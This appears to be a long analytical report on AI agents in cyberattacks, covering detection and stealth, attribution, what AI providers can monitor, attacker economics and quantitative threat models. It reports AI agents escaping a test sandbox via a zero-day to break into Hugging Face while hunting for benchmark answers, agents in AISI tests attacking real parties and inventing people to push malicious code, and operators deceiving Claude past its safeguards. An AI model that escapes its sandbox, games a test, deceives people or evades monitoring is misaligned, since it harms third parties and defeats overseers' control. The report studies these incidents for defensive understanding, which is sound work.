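Lin and colleagues tested agents alongside ten human professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, which splits the work among several agents, outperformed nine of the ten people, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note. Some versions cost $18 an hour. The agents were good at searching systematically and attacking several machines at once, but they reported more false findings than the professionals and struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces. The test was authorised, so it measured how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses, not whether they could stay hidden from staff trying to remove them.

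AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives better evidence on detection. In 2026 AISI's engineers let several models attack a separate copy of its research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the original but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in model fees. Engineers who knew the platform could follow the route afterwards, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

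A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of their aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. Detection can therefore depend on which monitoring product the victim has bought. The exercise doesn't show whether staff would have understood the alerts in time to stop the theft.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

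In November 2025, Anthropic described the first large AI-run campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including scanning networks, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People built the system around the model, chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to go from scanning to exploitation and which data to take.

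Claude made mistakes that the operators had to check for. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic estimates that people did only 10–20% of the work, and no other estimate is available. If that is right, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. The real gain was probably smaller, because checking for false claims takes time and the decisions left to people may have been the hardest part.

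In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no person directing it. The system got in through a malicious dataset, collected several credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with public models.

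The agents turned out to be several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that they had been working on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym and went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. They first used a zero-day in a program called Artifactory to reach the internet from a restricted test environment. People had designed the test and its restrictions, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or told the models to break in.

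The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. When the agents called a destructive function on the cloud systems, they only simulated its effect. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the speed and autonomy were new but the individual moves were not, and that much of the intrusion relied on exposed credentials. This reliance on credentials fits the attack-graph research, in which permissions matter at least as much as flaws once an intruder is inside.

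About two weeks after that intrusion ended, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in ten of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, but nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

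Later tests gave mixed results on whether newer models would behave this way. OpenAI built decoy targets into a copy of the ExploitGym setting. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations, reported in September, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so good behaviour in one doesn't guarantee it in the other.

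Criminals and spies have also gone further than the 2025 campaign. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in one case, attackers using AI had stolen credentials in under six hours. Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, so people were presumably still making some decisions.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who had moved beyond basic prompting and were using frameworks of several autonomous agents. One case involved a framework called CAIRN, and another involved a platform built on PentAGI, an openly available system for security testing. A person installs a system like PentAGI and sets a target, and the agents choose and carry out the steps. The same report described exploit_agent, which turned patches into exploits without human involvement.

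Attackers who use ready-made frameworks don't have to build the system around the model, which was one of the jobs people did in the 2025 campaign. By 30 October, the problem was serious enough that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, advised companies on "machine-speed intrusions" by such attackers.

We know about each of these cases because someone detected it, found the attacker's server or examined their own systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents succeed unnoticed. The number of known AI intrusions could also rise either because attackers use more AI or because defenders have learned to recognise it.

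### Why agents attract attention

An attacker who can complete every technical step still needs operational security, and agents have improved less at this than at the technical steps. Google Threat Intelligence Group has observed that agents running without restrictions leave conspicuous traces. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this observation. It averaged two or three actions a minute for more than four days, and a large share of those actions failed. Each failure could have left a record.

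Irregular found the same gap in its short tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well at evasion (51%), even though it was much worse at longer scenarios that require a whole attack, where its average success rate was 27% and Astra's was 59%. There were only 22 short tasks in all, so the evasion score is based on only a handful of them.

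Part of the explanation may be that most tests don't reward caution. On AISI's ranges, a model that sets off a hundred alarms gets the same score as one that sets off none. If developers choose and train models by such scores, they have no reason to make them stealthy, and stealth may improve quickly once somebody measures it. Automation also doesn't have to make attacks noisy, since Holm and Helgeson's tool Lore caused about as many serious alerts as tools that achieved nothing.

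Agents may also become harder to detect without being taught to hide, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 causes an alert that somebody investigates. An agent that needs 17,600 actions to reach its goal has an 83% chance of causing at least one such alert, while an agent that reaches the same goal in 500 actions has a 5% chance.

An agent's attempts to hide can expose it. In AISI's incident, the agent sent traffic through an anonymity network, which triggered the alert that ended the test. The connection stood out because AISI's research systems would rarely need to use such a network in ordinary work. An agent that doesn't know what is normal in an organisation can easily draw attention to itself, as can a human intruder.

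### Servers, accounts and identification

Attackers need somewhere to run their agents, a way to reach their models and a place to keep what they steal, and each of these can expose them. exploit_agent automated the attacks, but its operator left the server open to investigators.

Capable agents might help attackers run their servers more carefully. They might also make attackers more likely to be caught, because an attacker running a hundred intrusions has far more servers, accounts and stolen files to manage, and one mistake can reveal all the intrusions. Too few cases have been published to tell which effect is larger.

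Identifying an attacker is a separate problem from detecting the attack. Investigators often compare an intruder's techniques with those of known groups in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Balassone and colleagues argue that AI undermines this method. They instructed the same model to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using MITRE's descriptions. In the ten contests the attackers won, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating.

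That shows some resemblance, but it doesn't show that the imitation would fool investigators. Different groups of intruders use many of the same techniques, so an agent imitating one group might match another group's profile nearly as well. If 65% of its techniques matched the intended group's and 60% matched an unrelated group's, an investigator would have little reason to blame one over the other. A better test would give experienced analysts the records of real and imitated attacks and ask them which group carried out each one.

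Balassone and colleagues also found that the agents behaved alike whatever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten contests they won, the agents took over the defender's own management software and used it to control machines, though none of their profiles included an instruction to do this. If many attackers use the same few models, defenders will find it harder to tell groups apart by technique. But they may find it easier to recognise that a particular model was involved, and they could prepare for the techniques it tends to use.

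Besides an attacker's techniques, investigators can still follow payments, servers and accounts, and an AI company may have its own records. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company could reconstruct thousands of actions but couldn't tell which model had taken them. It suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. OpenAI identified the model five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

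### What AI providers can see

Using the best commercial models saves attackers effort but creates a new risk, because every request goes through another company's computers. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign this way, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Without AI, no single supplier could have seen so much of the work of a group attacking 30 organisations.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses automated classifiers to check activity as it happens, and looks for misuse afterwards. It applies stricter refusals to accounts that seem risky and monitors more of their activity at a time.

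Intent is hard to detect with these systems because an authorised security tester and a criminal can send almost identical requests. The operators of the 2025 campaign deceived Claude about the purpose of their work. Conversely, when Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the safeguards blocked them because the material contained real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Stricter safeguards would make both attacks and investigations of this kind harder.

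Providers can also miss what happens on their own systems. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, but the models in the test were running without them.

The largest gap in monitoring is models that attackers run on their own computers. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor it, ban users or withdraw it, and that users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Because exploit_agent ran partly on local models, no AI company could have seen everything it did.

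For now, attackers who want this privacy have to use weaker models. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. In July, Kimi K3 completed about as many steps of "The Last Ones" on average as Opus 4.6, a model from February. But it also completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, only three months after a model first did so. If the gap stays this small, monitoring by providers will delay attackers' private use of each new ability by only months.

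### Can speed replace stealth?

An attacker who finishes before anyone responds doesn't need to hide for long. In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time between an intruder's arrival and detection was 11 days (*M-Trends 2025*). The theft that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September took under six hours. In the simulated company network, Balassone and colleagues saw decisive results within two to three hours, and Singer and colleagues' successful attacks took under an hour.

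Comparing these numbers directly overstates the attackers' advantage. The 11 days come mostly from intrusions by people, many of whom were trying to stay quiet, and a noisy agent may not last as long. The two best-documented agent cases suggest that it could still last for days:

| | Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 9 July 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Security staff noticed | About 13 July | 28 July |
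| What revealed it | AI sorting of security alerts | General network monitoring |
| Time from alert to containment | Not published | About one hour |

AISI's staff needed only an hour once they had an alert, but up to three days had passed without anyone noticing. Both incidents ran through a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. Organisations like these can save time more easily before the first alert than after it.

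A faster agent can do more before defenders react to an alert, though speed alone doesn't make an alert less likely. In the earlier example, 17,600 actions bring an 83% chance of an alert whether they take four days or four minutes. But if defenders need an hour to shut the agent out, one that takes three actions a minute gets 180 more actions, while one that works a hundred times as fast gets 18,000, more than in the whole Hugging Face intrusion. Against defenders who respond in an hour, a fast enough agent could therefore set off alerts and still succeed.

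Defenders can shorten that hour by letting software respond automatically. The AI defenders in the simulated networks did this and stopped some attacks completely. But an automatic defender can also shut down a healthy system or, like alias2-mini, lock itself out. Companies that already hesitate to install patches automatically may hesitate even more to let an AI system disconnect their servers, while attackers don't have to keep the victim's business running.

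How far speed can replace stealth also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who copies a customer database in an hour keeps the copy, however quickly the victim reacts. Stolen credentials are less useful if the victim notices the theft, because it can cancel them, as Hugging Face did. A spy who wants to read a ministry's messages for a year gains almost nothing from getting in quickly if the ministry removes the spy the next day. Faster agents should therefore help thieves and extortionists more than spies, because spies need to stay undetected, which agents have so far been worst at.

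Speed also doesn't protect attackers from being identified. Investigators can spend months tracing the servers and accounts behind an intrusion that took six hours. Identification may matter little to a government's hackers, who seldom risk arrest at home. For a criminal in a country whose police cooperate with police in the victim's country, the risk of being identified can be the limit that remains after AI has made all the technical steps easy.

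## What limits the choice of targets and the damage done?

Attackers leave most vulnerable systems alone because they would gain too little from attacking them. They have to find a worthwhile victim and then turn access into money, useful information or damage. AI has reduced the effort needed to study victims and attack many of them, but it has done less to help attackers get paid or control the damage they cause.

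### Why careless people mostly escape

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Herley asks why most people ignore security advice yet rarely come to harm. Part of his answer is that potential victims far outnumber criminals. Even if two million criminals targeted two billion internet users, there would be a thousand users for every criminal, so hardly anyone could receive a determined attacker's full attention.

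A criminal who wants money can keep going only if the average gain from an attack, counting failures, is greater than the average cost. That cost includes finding the victim and turning access into money. Doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost of a mass attack such as spam, but it doubles the cost of a targeted attack because each victim takes work.

An untargeted attack can reach far more people than a targeted one for the same money. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, uses the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent an hour on each person, with the time valued at the US minimum wage, could approach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, this attacker would have to make about 900,000 times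 as much from each person approached.

Writing a more convincing message can't close that gap. In one experiment Herley cites, personal details raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%, only a 4.5-fold increase. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average, and must be able to recognise them from outside.

### Finding the few who would pay

Suppose a criminal has a list of 100,000 small companies, 100 of which would pay a $20,000 ransom, and a method for guessing which ones. Suppose also that the method is as accurate as the breast-cancer screening that Herley uses for comparison, which detects 94% of cases and wrongly flags 6.5% of healthy people. It would flag 94 companies that would pay and about 6,500 that wouldn't.

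| Full cost of attacking one company | Profit from attacking all 100,000 | Profit from attacking only the flagged companies |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$198 million | −$11.3 million |
| $200 | −$18 million | $0.56 million |
| $10 | $1.0 million | $1.81 million |
| $1 | $1.90 million | $1.87 million |

If an attack costs $2,000 per company, the criminal loses money even with a good way of choosing targets. At $200, about 6,600 companies become worth attacking. Only six of the other 93,000 would pay, so attacking them would bring in an average of $1.28 per company, and they stay safe until the cost falls below that. Cheaper attacks can therefore put thousands more companies at risk at once, and further savings may change little until attacks cost almost nothing.

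### Attackers who reuse what works

Profit also explains why attackers ignore most of the flaws in the machines they do attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that building an exploit costs a lot once, while keeping an old one in use costs almost nothing. The old exploit loses value only as owners install fixes. If N machines exist, a share θ of them is vulnerable at first and owners patch at a rate λ, then after time t the exploit still works on

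N × θ × e^(−λt)

machines. If 90% of owners patch within six months, an exploit that worked on 100,000 machines will work on 10,000 after six months and 1,000 after a year. The attacker waits until the extra income from a new exploit justifies the cost of building it. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens up no new machines, so it is hardly ever worth building.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on more than two million records of pairs of attacks, collected from customers of the security firm Symantec up to 2013. Attackers mostly used one exploit per software version and preferred flaws that were simple to exploit. When two attacks on similar machines came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. In one apparent exception, attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, but the second was the first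 with its code rearranged and its variables renamed. Making it took almost no work, so this case supports the model.

The model leaves most of the variation in the number of attacked machines unexplained, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right may not matter much for judging AI, because attackers should reuse old exploits less whether AI lets them write new ones with less effort or makes up for the shortage of skilled writers.

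### If studying a victim were nearly free

Herley's reasoning implies that if researching each victim took little effort, ordinary people would face the kind of attack that used to be worthwhile only against the rich. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predict this in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argue that attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one, and that language models could let them do both. A criminal could search each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to recover or keep private, instead of locking everyone's files and demanding a standard ransom.

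Researchers tested the idea on half a million emails from about 150 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were real. An ordinary scanning tool found about 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. The model also found an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could have used. Processing all the emails cost between $60 and $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or roughly 40 to 70 cents per employee.

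That price is trivial for an extortionist who hopes for thousands of dollars, but a spammer could not earn it back. In the spam campaign Herley describes, each email earned $0.000008. Making the emails 4.5 times as effective would add less than 0.003 cents each, so spending even one cent to personalise each email would cost over 350 times the extra revenue. Research that costs almost nothing should therefore change extortion and fraud long before it changes bulk spam.

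AI could also change how scams look. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that an implausible email keeps scammers from wasting time on sceptical people, who don't reply to it. If AI handles the conversations, sceptics' replies would take up little of the scammers' time. Scammers would then have less reason to put sceptics off, and their messages should become more believable.

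The work-averse model makes a different prediction, because learning more about a victim doesn't reduce the work of developing a new exploit. It does make each victim more profitable, which in the model leads attackers to introduce the next exploit sooner. If AI also removed almost all of that work, attackers could add new exploits at any time, even for small gains. We should then see several exploits in use against one software version, and more attacks on obscure programs.

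### An attacker who moved on

The best-documented test of these predictions is a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which many organisations use to protect their networks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords, which worked where there was no second login check. Amazon's investigators saw no use of any flaw in the firewalls.

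Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write the software, plan the attacks and suggest what to do inside networks, work that would normally have taken a larger and more skilled team. In several organisations the attacker stole the complete database of staff passwords and then targeted the backup systems, as ransomware groups often do before locking files.

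The choice of victims fits Herley's description of a mass attacker. Amazon found no preference for any industry, and the attacker apparently targeted whatever the scans found. The campaign also fits the work-averse model, since old methods worked and the attacker had no reason to develop new ones.

It fits less well with the prediction of attacks that are both broad and tailored. The attacker did use AI to study individual victims, and in one case gave it a full description of a network and asked for a plan. But the plans often failed because the victims had installed fixes or closed off the services involved, and the attacker couldn't adapt the plans. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

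That also made business sense. If AI makes easy victims less work to attack, every day spent on a difficult one means giving up more easy ones. Good defences may therefore protect an organisation from this kind of attacker even as AI improves, as long as many worse-defended organisations remain. They would help less against an attacker who wants that particular organisation. The campaign ended before the models that were much better at writing exploits appeared in April, so it can't show what a similar attacker could do with them.

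Later data show attackers reusing their tools while exploiting a wide range of flaws. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counted 215 flaws under attack in the first half of the year, of which 17 dated from 2020 or earlier. One campaign used the same six tools after getting in through any of 13 flaws, and a ransomware operation used one set of tools with ten flaws. The work-averse model predicts this reuse of tools with different flaws if the flaws are in different products and so open up different machines. The 215 flaws affected products from 98 makers, and 67 of those makers had only one flaw on the list. That could be an early sign of attackers turning to less common software, but it is weak evidence without the same count for earlier years.

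### How criminals have adopted AI

The FortiGate attacker may not be typical. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They picked out 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, read thousands of them, and later extended the study to July 2026.

They found a lot of interest but little disruption. AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners got little from them because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. The clearest changes were in businesses that had been automated for years, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Forum members began using Claude widely for programming in January 2026, but mostly for ordinary code that any online business might need.

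Many then had trouble making money. In a common story on the forums in 2026, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that nobody would pay for it. Some romance scammers said they were losing victims to AI companions. Herley describes the same effect in mass attacks, where easier production attracts competitors and lowers the value of each victim or stolen password.

Open forums are a poor place to look for the most capable criminals, who may talk only in private. Hughes and colleagues respond that successful methods usually lead to a trade in tools, guides and services. They found no such trade in AI agents for running attacks or cashing out. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary cybercrime, but weaker evidence about a small group that is making good money from AI and doesn't want rivals.

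Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a different population, the people Anthropic caught misusing its models, in operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals, and its cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. These cases show what some criminals can now do, but the forums are a better guide to what most of them are doing. Both accounts can be true if a minority has gained a great deal from AI.

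Some of that minority are ransomware groups. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that the group behind Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen passwords and let them try to take control of victims' networks. Estimates of how often attackers use AI depend on what counts as use. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a figure of 84%, while Rapid7 saw AI used in 8% of incidents between July and September. An attack could count as "linked" to AI because of one well-written email, so the 84% doesn't reliably measure the share of attacks that AI carried out or made possible.

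### Getting paid

For a criminal, access to a system is only worth what it can earn. Herley's example is bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice. The supply of mules therefore limited this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords, and an AI model that stole more passwords would have changed little.

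Ransomware avoids that problem because victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency. The criminal still has to set a price, persuade the victim to pay and launder the payment. AI has already helped with the first two. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* says a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, in a campaign that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes as data extortion. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude read the stolen financial records to choose suitable ransom amounts and wrote demands designed to frighten each victim.

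Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion three months earlier, although the victims here were organisations rather than ordinary people. Whether it earns more than a standard demand depends on how many victims pay and how much. A well-chosen price helps only if the victim believes paying will solve the problem.

Two attacks in 2026 were more automated. The security firm Sysdig called JadePuffer, a July case, the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). People had still helped prepare it, according to CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026). In September, attackers using 3AM ransomware stole financial data from a UK school estate (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK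 School Estate Compromise*). Baciu found signs of a person at the keyboard in some parts of that attack and of an AI agent in others (*3AM Hits European Schools*). Both cases concern the intrusion much more than the payment.

The need to launder ransom payments is a harder limit for AI to remove. After the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins to a ransomware group in 2021, US investigators traced the money and recovered about 64 of them within a month. Lack of trust between criminals is another obstacle. In 2024 a ransomware group's partner attacked the US payment processor Change Healthcare, whose parent company paid $22 million. The group apparently kept all of it, leaving the partner unpaid but still holding the stolen data. A second gang then used that data to demand more money. AI could move funds through more accounts or write a better negotiating message, but it can't make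 criminals honour a deal, and victims have less reason to pay when they have seen others pay twice.

### Making use of stolen secrets

A spy doesn't need the victim to pay, but stolen documents are useless until someone finds the important ones and acts on them. An intelligence agency that copies ten million emails may have enough translators and analysts to read only a few thousand. The Enron experiment suggests that AI could remove much of this limit. At the experiment's price per email, searching ten million would cost between $1,200 and $2,000.

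Reading stolen material may be AI's largest contribution to espionage, and AI could be used on material stolen years ago as well as on new thefts. It would also make junior officials, small suppliers and relatives of important people better targets, because nobody would have to read their messages by hand.

Whoever reads the collected information still has to know which facts matter to a government and which are new to it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes presented public information as an important discovery. An analyst can check a few such mistakes, but not thousands a day. Even a correct report has no effect if it reaches a minister after the decision, or if using it would reveal how the agency got it.

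### Damaging a particular plant

Sabotaging an industrial system requires knowledge that is often specific to one site. Two power stations may use the same controllers for different purposes, and switching off a controller may do nothing if the operators have a backup. In December 2015, attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months inside the networks of the companies that supplied them. The attackers had not learned enough to make the blackout last, and engineers restored power within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand.

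AI can help an attacker understand stolen manuals, diagrams and control software, which reduces the need for specialist engineers. In AISI's tests, a model completed an attack on a simulated industrial network in at least some attempts. But the attacker still has to steal the documents, and many plants contain old or altered equipment that no document describes correctly. Serious saboteurs may also need to build a copy of the equipment to test their tools, which requires machinery that AI doesn't supply.

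Disruption is easier to cause when it doesn't have to be precise. The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline got into its business computers with a single stolen password but did not take over the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution, and fuel shortages followed along the US East Coast. AI could therefore lead to more physical disruption by helping ordinary ransomware groups, even if it gives them no understanding of how a pipeline works.

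### What states need besides code

Governments have more money than criminals, but they struggle with organisation. In his 2022 book *No Shortcuts*, the political scientist Max Smeets lists five things a state needs for military cyber operations: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He considers people the most important, including linguists, lawyers, administrators and planners as well as hackers.

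AI could supply many exploits and tools, and do some of the work of translators, programmers and system administrators. This should help small states most, because they struggle to recruit these specialists, while large agencies already have them. AI helps less with organisation. Someone still has to decide which targets are legal and useful, keep two agencies from interfering with each other in the same network, and judge whether an attack is worth revealing a method that took years to develop. If AI produces ten times as many opportunities to attack, these decisions could become the bottleneck.

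Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* argues that making a cyber operation faster to prepare, more intense in its effects or better controlled tends to make the other two worse. The attacker depends on systems that somebody else designed and runs. Learning how they behave takes time, and an attacker who hurries is more likely to be discovered, to fail or to cause damage in the wrong place. Maschmeyer studied Russian-linked operations in Ukraine and concluded that this trade-off explains why they often achieved less than people expected.

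AI should ease the trade-off by shortening the time it takes to learn a system. The trade-off would remain, because attackers can learn some things only by changing the system and seeing what happens. Leaving decisions to an agent may even reduce control, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a target nobody had chosen. That would be a serious drawback for a state that wants to put limited pressure on an opponent. AI's speed helps attackers more if they don't care where the damage spreads, because they need less control.

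### Where the largest losses come from

Losses from cyberattacks are very unequal. In a 2020 study of past incidents, the Cyentia Institute put a typical loss at about $200,000, but about one incident in ten cost more than $20 million. If half of all incidents cost no more than $200,000, then out of 100 incidents, the 50 smallest losses would total at most $10 million and the ten largest at least $200 million. A large increase in small attacks could therefore add less to total losses than a few more very large ones.

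The most expensive known attack, NotPetya, caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017, by a White House estimate. Five companies (Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk and Mondelez) bore roughly a fifth of it. Russian military hackers started the attack by tampering with updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread using stolen passwords and Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The attackers clearly failed to control it, since the damage went far beyond Ukraine and reached Russian companies.

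Change Healthcare's attackers needed only a stolen password to get in, because the remote-access page they used had no second login check. The attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3.1 billion in 2024, or 140 times the ransom, and delayed payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States. The damage was so large because much of the US health system depended on one company.

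That ratio shows a gap in the economic models. Herley's reasoning helps predict which attacks will be profitable, but an attack that earns a criminal very little can still cost its victims billions. If AI makes low-profit attacks worthwhile, harm could rise much faster than criminal income.

New flaws can cause severe harm too. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a zero-day in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Because the program already held the files Cl0p wanted, the group didn't have to study its victims first or move through their networks. Zero-days in software like this let attackers avoid several of the usual limits, so AI that found more of them would be far more useful to extortionists than AI that found the same number in ordinary programs.

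## How do threat models put numbers on what AI adds?

A threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it and what damage would follow. Some researchers give each part a number and multiply them to estimate how much extra damage results when AI makes a step easier. The most detailed published study found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of nine kinds of attack. But most of its inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and for eight of the nine kinds it used a language model in place of human experts.

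### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early framework in March 2025. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and Mandiant's records of real intrusions. From these they chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting messages, zero-day attacks and two common attacks on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). For each type, they used Mandiant's data and experts' estimates to find the steps that took attackers the most time, money or skill.

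They compare the method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, a security team could track the cost of a fixed set of attacks as AI improves. They measured success rates in tests, not costs, and used those rates to map roughly where costs might fall.

The tests were 50 unpublished puzzles from the firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), chosen to match the costly steps. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could enter 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium puzzles and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that such a model could make attackers faster but not give them breakthrough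 abilities.

By autumn 2026 the order of these skills had reversed. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited flaws every time but evaded detection only 52% of the time. The two sets of tests differ, so the rise in evasion from 40% to 52% may mean little, but the change in exploitation is too large to dismiss for that reason. A defender who had used the 2025 results to rank where AI would help attackers most would have put exploitation last.

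### SaferAI's model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to estimate damage in dollars. Their model, which the non-profit SaferAI led, came out in December 2025. For each kind of attack, they calculate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product. Its steps are tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as initial access and lateral movement, and the attacker has to complete every step included. If sᵢ means success at step i and B is an AI model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), then

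P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each term is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker completed the previous one and has an AI model with that score. Including only the previous step is enough if an attacker must complete all the earlier steps to reach each one. The formula also has to count a partial success, such as copying half the files, as either a success or a failure.

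Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Experts estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI can solve a given task and all easier ones.

They considered using an attack tree of one typical network instead, but rejected this for three reasons. AI may help in different ways on different networks, so one network can't represent them all. Little data exists on specific set-ups. And a full tree would need more estimates than any group of experts could supply. Using at most 14 tactics keeps the number of questions manageable, but it makes each question harder. For example, an expert asked about lateral movement has to average over thousands of different companies and over every time the intruder moves between machines.

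The nine scenarios cover five levels of attacker, which the researchers took from a scale by the US research organisation RAND:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing for access to sell |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small business; ransomware against a large company |
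| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a small electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| Top unit of a leading state | Theft of secrets from a weapons maker |

### Where the estimates come from

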